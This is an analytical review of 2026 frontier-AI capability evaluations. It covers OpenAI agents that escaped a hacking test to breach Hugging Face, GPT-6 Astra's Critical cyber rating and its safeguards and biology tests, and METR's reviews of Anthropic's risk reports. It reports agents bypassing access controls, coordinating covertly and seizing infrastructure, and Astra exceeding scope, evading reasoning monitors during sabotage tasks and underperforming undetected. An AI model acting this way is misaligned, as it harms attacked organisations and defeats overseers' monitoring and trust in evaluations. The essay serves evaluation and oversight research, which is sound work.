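There is a much stronger case that the unreleased model was Critical. OpenAI had promised that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee would review the incident under the Preparedness Framework, but it gave no rating for the model in its first statement or its August summary of the findings. The missing rating is harder to justify given how OpenAI treated Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra found two zero-days and chained them together during testing. OpenAI applied Critical precautions to Astra before it was sure of the rating. The unreleased model had exploited unknown flaws in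 real systems, so it is difficult to see how OpenAI could have ruled out Critical for it.

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the unreleased model and of models derived from it. In practice this was at least as strict as the halt required for a Critical model, but it came after the attack. A published rating would still have shown outsiders how OpenAI applies the definition to a real case.

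The unreleased model may not strictly be a false negative, because OpenAI was still measuring its abilities when it escaped. OpenAI's bigger failure was missing earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent get forbidden internet access. On 5 July, responders found that agents in a hacking test had taken control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI fixed the known problems, resumed hacking tests on 7 July and released GPT-5.6 Sol two days later.

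The responders treated the break-in as a security problem, and the leaders of the response didn't yet understand how the agents were communicating. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. But an agent's success in breaking into a real system is also evidence of what it can do. OpenAI would be better protected if its rules required security staff to report every such success to the Safety Advisory Group, and the group to consider it before the next release.

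Even a correct High rating should have led to stronger precautions. Johnston pointed out that the models had worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer argue, as it had about GPT-5.3-Codex, that it didn't need safeguards against misalignment because the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI might reply that those safeguards apply only to large-scale internal use, not to tests or use by a few staff. But OpenAI had tools that monitor models' written reasoning and was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

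### Was the threshold unclear?

The threshold was too unclear to settle this case. People who accepted the same facts could still disagree about whether Hugging Face was hardened and whether a group of agents counts as a model. More testing would not answer either question.

When OpenAI announced in August that it was revising the framework, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the thresholds date from 2023, when models were far from reaching them. Vague definitions were reasonable then, but by July 2026 OpenAI needed one precise enough to apply within days.

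A useful revision would define a hardened target before a model attacks one. The definition could require, for example, current security updates and a team watching for intruders. The revision should also state that OpenAI will judge a model by what a group of its copies can do together. These changes would make it harder for OpenAI to move the threshold after an incident, though some judgement would still be needed.

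### Did the tests miss an ability?

The tests had a gap that matches the disputed condition quite closely. VulnLMP, the only test the system card listed under the Critical threshold for hacking, measured whether a model could find and exploit flaws in software whose source code it could read. This addresses the condition about zero-days in many systems, but provides much less evidence about whether a model can plan a whole attack on a live network. OpenAI had evidence about that ability from Irregular and AISI, but their tests were either narrower or used targets less well defended than a real company. The agents attacked Hugging Face's production systems without having the source code.

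The incident also involved more effort than an ordinary test run. OpenAI let some agents use far more reasoning than its products allow, and the agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to find and join other agents. Some kept working for days after finding the string the test asked for, because they wrongly predicted that the grader would reject it. VulnLMP runs also lasted for days, so time alone doesn't explain why the incident differed from the tests. The tests weren't designed to measure what agents could do by sharing discoveries across separate tasks.

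Impossible tasks seem to have made this more likely. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Failing one of them would make a model look weak in the scores, even if it had spent the time breaking into a real company.

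It is less clear that the tests underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol in particular. OpenAI wrote in July that the incident implied the abilities AISI had measured "do apply in real-world settings". On that view, the intrusion confirmed the test results more than it contradicted them. To find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol had a hidden Critical ability, OpenAI would have to run a group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents in a sealed copy of a defended network, without help from the stronger model, and increase the budget until the results stopped improving.

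An outside investigation did not settle this either. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis in August, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their task was to study the models' behaviour, not to review the High rating.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

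Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached real systems during tests, and said it had stopped testing them on hacking (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. These incidents can reveal an ability that tests missed, because one confirmed break-in shows that a model can succeed in those conditions. Judging how reliably it succeeds also requires a count of failed attempts, and judging whether it reaches a threshold requires an assessment of how well protected the target was. Anthropic's testers had connected its models to the internet by mistake, so getting online was no evidence of skill, whereas OpenAI's models had to defeat controls to do it. The incidents also depend on whether a model attempts a break-in.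 AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A model that never leaves its test environment may be unable to do so, or may not have tried.

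## GPT-6 Astra: development paused, then release with restrictions

OpenAI was still securing its research systems after the Hugging Face intrusion when it began evaluating its next model, Astra. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. It announced this the next day and stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, limiting the strongest hacking functions to selected testers.

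### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

News reports tended to describe one pause. OpenAI had in fact stopped several kinds of work, for different reasons and lengths of time.

| What OpenAI held back | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet-connected tools | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI soon restored a limited version, then cleared each workload separately |
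| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | OpenAI was still raising its safety and security standards for training | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of the stricter controls | The finding announced on 7 August | Until each workload complied |
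| The release of Astra | Both | An unspecified number of weeks, ending on 3 September |

The two-week training pause probably had little to do with Astra's test results. OpenAI wrote that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident but gave no dates. If it began when the company discovered the intrusion, around 20 July, it would have ended before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety concerns, and linked it to the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models.

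That rule calls for a halt, but OpenAI stopped only the Astra workloads that didn't meet the new controls. On 18 August, it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. This approach fits the rule if the new controls were the Critical standard that OpenAI still had to write, but OpenAI never published them as one. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies". OpenAI also restarted the large run for Astra's successors four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

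The controls were substantial, though. Automated detectors now examined a model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to more powerful monitors. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes, whereas in July it had taken about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If an alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered.

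### A perfect score on ExploitBench

The most widely reported evidence for the Critical rating was also some of the weakest. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the fix, but no working example of an attack. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any one of them achieves this.

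Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The test gave full marks for one success in five attempts, which is generous, but a perfect score on 41 flaws still takes some consistency. A model equally good at every flaw would need to succeed in about 56 per cent of its attempts to have an even chance of a perfect score. Because Astra already had a perfect score at the lowest setting, the result can't show how much it gains from more effort.

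OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, which dated from 2023, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to take control of the program. A real attacker could do the same to a target that hadn't updated its software. But this isn't evidence that a model can find a new flaw in current software, which the Critical definition requires.

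OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attack, which memorisation can't explain. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) described the 20-flaw set as ExploitBench itself. This makes the evidence easy to misread, because Astra got its perfect score on the old flaws and found the two zero-days while being tested on the new set.

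### The other benchmarks

Astra scored much lower on ExploitGym, another public test that starts from known flaws. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it solved 42.4 per cent of the tasks, or roughly 370 of 869. The test gives no marks for partial progress and covers a wider range of software, including the Linux kernel, the core of many servers' operating systems.

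Another difference is that ExploitGym counts an attack only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the assigned flaw. On ExploitBench, Astra substituted a flaw it remembered, which would have scored nothing on ExploitGym. This rule protects against memorised answers and shortcuts, but it can also hide real ability, because ExploitGym records a failure even when a model breaks in through a new flaw it found itself.

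OpenAI also found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro could not reliably identify which part of the code had caused a crash, so it would have marked some correct answers wrong. OpenAI reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer and replaced the grader with an AI agent that checks the cause more closely.

Contamination is less of a concern on SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, because its 262 compiled programs come from 19 privately developed ones. With four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7 per cent. OpenAI had just adopted this test, and Astra left only about two programs unsolved.

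OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench, whose 22 targets imitate parts of OpenAI's systems, was harder. Astra broke 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. If the two models were equally able, a gap this large would occur only about four times in a thousand. OpenAI stressed that its security doesn't depend on any one of these components, because further layers surround them. But those layers matter much more when a model can break nearly half of such targets.

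### Breaking into a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tests in which its security experts watched Astra attack widely used, hardened software. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they couldn't suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a problem). It ran at very high reasoning effort.

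Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which it did after another 12 hours. Had they not checked, OpenAI would have credited Astra with defeating protections that the test version didn't have.

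In less than 12 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened configuration of the operating system and used one to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

These results closely match the part of the Critical definition about zero-days in hardened systems, and they are hard to explain by memorization or luck. But OpenAI's definition calls for exploits in "many" such systems, and the experts tested only a few. The successes show what Astra can do at least once, given the source code and a lot of compute. OpenAI didn't say how many attempts failed, so nobody can estimate from these results how often an attacker would succeed.

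### Irregular's outside tests

Irregular tested Astra on a larger number of real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
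| Elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 long scenarios, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the nine had never been solved by an OpenAI model before. On FrontierCyber, Astra's discoveries included zero-days in a widely deployed database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile phone. Not all of these would be enough for a serious attack on their own. For example, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so an attacker would need another flaw to escape it.

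Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. OpenAI's experts reported success against two hardened targets. Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "hardened", which neither company defined publicly. Irregular also tested without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and many subagents. Someone who read only Irregular's results would have had reason to doubt the Critical rating. Irregular's earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had similarly missed an improvement that OpenAI found with more elicitation.

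Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. With so few challenges, its true success rate on similar targets could be as high as 35 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Irregular also sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions match the models' results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Results on the lower tiers may therefore give little warning before a model next solves an Elite challenge.

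The evasion result is more reassuring. Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but no better at hiding, so the added risk to a company with an alert security team may be smaller than the other scores imply. The Astra models later succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy network, but no security team was watching, so that result doesn't show whether they could evade one.

### Scores the public version would not reach

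A customer who paid for Astra in September could not have reproduced most of these results. OpenAI noted beside its benchmark charts that they showed Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not as most people would use it. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security professionals, has had two levels since August, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, while Red also covers simulated attacks.

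OpenAI measured how much security work Astra completes with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Type of request | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a test exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks for a security team | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws, but it fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of advanced hacking requests. If the same refusals applied during the benchmarks, some of the scores could understate what the model can do without safeguards.

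The rise from 2.4 to 92 per cent reflects a change in permission, not ability. The public version has the same skill behind refusals and filters, so the Critical rating still applies to it. An attacker who gets past the safeguards, or steals an approved user's account, gains much of what OpenAI meant to restrict. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) complained that OpenAI had shipped the model without the part that earned the rating. That fairly describes what customers could do with the model, but it understates the capability of what OpenAI was running on its servers.

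At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the testers included the US government and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but the company wouldn't name the organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that even the ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it within days. The staggered launch annoyed users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

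### Why OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

To release Astra, OpenAI had to show that it had sufficiently reduced the risk of someone using the model to attack hardened systems and the risk of the model taking harmful, unauthorised action.

OpenAI relied on several layers of protection against misuse, including refusals, real-time filters and restrictions on suspicious accounts. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because attacking programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. The test covered the model alone, without the filters that should catch some of the remaining 8.5 per cent.

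Four private red-teaming companies looked for ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways around them that produced help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against these. The search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and part of it used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Here too the result depended on effort. The outside testers' failure to find a serious weakness is useful evidence, but OpenAI's findings suggest that more searching would turn up others.

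The evidence on unauthorised action was mixed. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult or impossible ExploitGym tasks and left a tempting route into the surrounding security systems, much like the one its agents had taken in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. However, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that independent tests had found Astra exceeding its permitted scope. OpenAI's test closely resembled an incident it already knew about, so the result doesn't guarantee that Astra will behave well elsewhere.

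OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised action, and can pause a task when it finds them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on the day of release that Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes completed sabotage tasks. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* described a model that behaves better in alignment tests but whose reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

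When OpenAI told it to, Astra could also underperform on tests without being detected. This makes its low scores harder to trust, including the ones that kept it below Critical in biology. It doesn't cast doubt on the Critical cyber rating, because underperforming can't raise a score.

### A cautious rating and a quick release

The gate worked well for detecting danger. OpenAI announced its doubts the day after forming them, and applied Critical precautions more than three weeks before it was sure. Waiting for proof would have left a model with these abilities under weaker controls, only weeks after other models had escaped from a test. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability.

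The rating also affected which safeguards OpenAI applied. On 22 September, OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, rated them High and gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would presumably have received much the same safeguards if OpenAI had rated it High.

The decision to release is harder to assess. OpenAI launched Astra publicly 27 days after its "cannot rule out" statement, and only 16 days after reporting that many Astra workloads were still too insecure to run. It had been adding cyber safeguards since February and had many people working on the problem, so the short timeline doesn't prove carelessness. But the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI published no figure for how many attacks could get through or how long the safeguards should resist an expert. Outsiders therefore couldn't apply the standard OpenAI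 used to accept the safeguards, even though OpenAI had demanded strong evidence before it would rate Astra below Critical.

OpenAI had also written the threshold, run most of the tests, chosen the standard for release and made the final decision. It published the full system card on the day of the launch, so outside experts could not challenge the reasoning beforehand. The government had little formal role. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

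Forlini reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. That gives the company a reason to avoid a scandal over misuse, but also a reason to get its best hacking model to customers quickly.

Some critics doubted that a company's temporary pause could be enough. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem seemed "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought. *OpenAI tightens controls*, an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, mentions lawmakers' calls for action and a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A law could require an outside body to approve the safeguards of any Critical model before release. This would address the complaint about self-policing better than another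 company promise, but the body would need staff able to test such a model in weeks.

OpenAI's strongest defence is that a longer delay would also have done harm. Defenders need good models to find flaws before attackers do, and during the July intrusion Hugging Face had to turn to a Chinese open-source model because Anthropic's refused to help. OpenAI had partly met that need on 10 August, three days after the Astra announcement, by giving approved defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Urgent defensive work was therefore a good reason to give Astra to selected defenders, but a weaker reason to offer it to every paying customer within days.

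### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI released a more specialised model to a much smaller group. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the limits that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model does better than Astra on most hacking tasks. OpenAI gave it first to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to include all Red customers over the following weeks.

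OpenAI said that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They had also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Each exploit could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. In a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, researchers had produced less than a fifth as many.

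The comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because the researchers may have used more time and computing power in the later study. They also took part in the work, so the figures don't show what the model does alone. Still, the results make it harder to argue that OpenAI had overrated the GPT-6 generation in September.

GPT-6 Cyber also shows how quickly a capability result can go out of date. OpenAI trains its Cyber models both to refuse less and to hack better, and within about two months of Astra's release it had one that surpassed Astra. OpenAI's framework has no threshold above Critical to trigger stronger safeguards as such models improve, so OpenAI has to decide case by case how much more to restrict each one.

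O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricted access gives large companies a useful head start, but worries about the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on. Few of them can afford a corporate security programme, and they will face automated attacks once similar models become widely available. OpenAI's researchers have been finding flaws in Firefox and Linux, but these are among the best-known and best-supported open-source projects. A small project gets no head start unless someone at OpenAI or one of its customers chooses to examine it.

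## Negative findings under outside review

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". These included chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, which gives a model several attempts and keeps the best one.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, had credited Anthropic with using chain-of-thought prompting, partly because of conversations with its staff. He also pointed out that Anthropic now called the effect of the missing elicitation small, which was hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. He argued that a developer can use light elicitation on a model far below a threshold if it leaves a large enough margin and has the full test ready before a model gets close. But he thought the difference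 between decent and excellent elicitation could be "large and unpredictable", which makes it hard to know how large the margin should be.

Anthropic only partly corrected these omissions in its later system cards. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it reported hacking scores based on 30 attempts per puzzle. But in April 2026 it ran hacking tests of Mythos Preview with extended reasoning switched off, and again disclosed oversights that could have led it to underestimate a model. Both times the public learned of the problem from Anthropic, and even Stein-Perlman, who was paying close attention in 2024, had believed the opposite.

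### Astra's biology tests

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking but only High for biology. In biology, High means a model can give novices meaningful help with known threats, while Critical means it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without human help.

OpenAI took some care to keep refusals from hiding Astra's abilities. In one of its four tests for the High level, Astra correctly answered 63 per cent of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. But it had refused or held back on 16 questions. OpenAI counted those as correct, which raised the score to 90 per cent and put Astra above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests instead of two.

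For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments, mostly with unpublished data that the model could not have memorised. The tests are a proxy for the ability to design new pathogens, which OpenAI considers one of the main bottlenecks. OpenAI also reported results for a helpful-only version of the model on three of the tests.

| What the model must predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra, helpful-only | Indicative threshold |
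|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| How readily certain animal viruses enter cells | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on one, so refusals don't explain the low scores. To reach the threshold on the last test, Astra would have had to give the mutations that actually occurred about 40 times as much probability, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

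The virus shell result was much closer to the threshold. A simple open-weight model scores 0.288 on this test, so Astra's score was about three-quarters of the way from that baseline to the threshold. With 1,100 variants to predict, chance would rarely move the score by more than about 0.05, so it probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Weak elicitation might explain it, since OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound.

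The thresholds are also uncertain, and OpenAI called all four preliminary. It set the threshold for the virus shell on the advice of internal and external experts. For the other three, it combined internal discussion with a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the viral evolution test it also used a statistical baseline. If OpenAI had set the virus shell threshold at 0.50 instead of 0.600, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it.

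A model might be dangerous even if it fails these four tests. OpenAI argues, reasonably, that a model that does badly on the protein test probably can't design something new, because that task is less constrained and therefore harder. But OpenAI also says such predictions are useful because they reduce trial and error in the laboratory. An expert with a good laboratory might accept more trial and error and still benefit from the model's other skills, which the tests don't measure.

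SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before release and found more progress than OpenAI's prediction tests had shown. In one task, models had to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two versions of Astra were also the first models SecureBio had tested that could produce workable protein designs within the limits of its task. Designing a protein is far from designing a pathogen, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's conclusion. But it makes the nearly identical scores of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on two of OpenAI's tests less reassuring, because a test can also miss real progress, as Meta's hacking test did in 2024.

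### The hint in a retired test

OpenAI reported two older biology tests for the last time. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model how many would bind, but it was always one, and some interim versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test's software. With that information, a model could score 20 per cent on average by guessing, not far below the old threshold of 30 per cent.

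Astra and its helpful-only version both scored zero despite the leak, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. The zeros are suspicious because choosing one candidate at random would sometimes succeed. Astra may have named several candidates or none, in which case its score reflects the form of its answers more than its knowledge.

The other retired test had models design DNA and used another AI model's predictions to grade the designs. OpenAI worried that as models improved, it would become harder to tell real skill from imitation of the grader's mistakes. Astra won 11 per cent of comparisons with a widely available design method, below the 90 per cent threshold.

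OpenAI had started work on the replacements before it tested Astra, and Astra was below the threshold on the old tests too. The company therefore didn't avoid a Critical rating by changing tests. But it no longer considers two of its three earlier biology tests good enough, and it had relied on low scores from both.

### Mythos 5.2 and the next jump

In November 2026, Anthropic similarly concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns new types of weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

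Anthropic's experience with hacking supports his doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly at writing exploits, which gave little indication of how good Mythos Preview would be. Similarly, a finding that Mythos 5.2 is below the biology threshold is only weak evidence about its successor.

Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem for misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant capabilities will "change suddenly with scale".

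### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

The August report estimates the risk of catastrophe from several sources, including models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document. Anthropic also found that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had an unnoticed gap for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from such misuse. The earlier estimate was too low because of an error in the safeguards rather than a missed ability.

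In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but not whether its tests had been run well. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

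METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

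METR was also not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. It had raised one reason for concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak and worried about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and the developer would then underestimate the risk however many tests it ran.

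METR has relied partly on models' limited capability since at least its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This argument gets weaker with every new model, and METR has found it increasingly hard to measure how limited the models still are. In June, METR (2026) could not find an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about which information mattered. METR also based this judgment on the general trend in capabilities and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

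By September, METR (2026) was basing its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR approved it. METR's opinion is still useful because its staff know how evaluations go wrong, but it offers little protection against a mistake Anthropic made in its own tests and didn't notice.

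### A warning threshold that Anthropic may have missed

METR's reviews of a different danger, the automation of AI research, found problems that Anthropic's own reports had not resolved. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was low. METR agreed with the claim only after seeing further evidence. The claim was probably right, but the report alone gave outsiders no good reason to believe it.

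The August report repeated the conclusion, though by then Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since the February report, so being below it in August did not mean the same thing as in February.

METR got much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That autumn, Anthropic itself said that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross its threshold.

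If METR is right, Anthropic's August finding was a false negative, and it took outsiders with access to private data to identify it. The consequences were probably small, since METR thought the risk was low. But an early warning is meant to come while the risk is low, and a four-month delay leaves less time to prepare.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

METR could see more in November because Anthropic had changed its terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and relies on them to share evidence and conclusions with the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, office space and internal tools. Boero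 (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

Those removals were extensive. Alongside its November review, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

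Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves, and another expert might have interpreted it differently. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, made a related objection in September, before either company's evaluators had started. She thought outside verification was valuable but premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. In her view, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. METR's study illustrates the problem. The access made METR's conclusion better informed, but other researchers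 can't use the redacted evidence to improve the methods.

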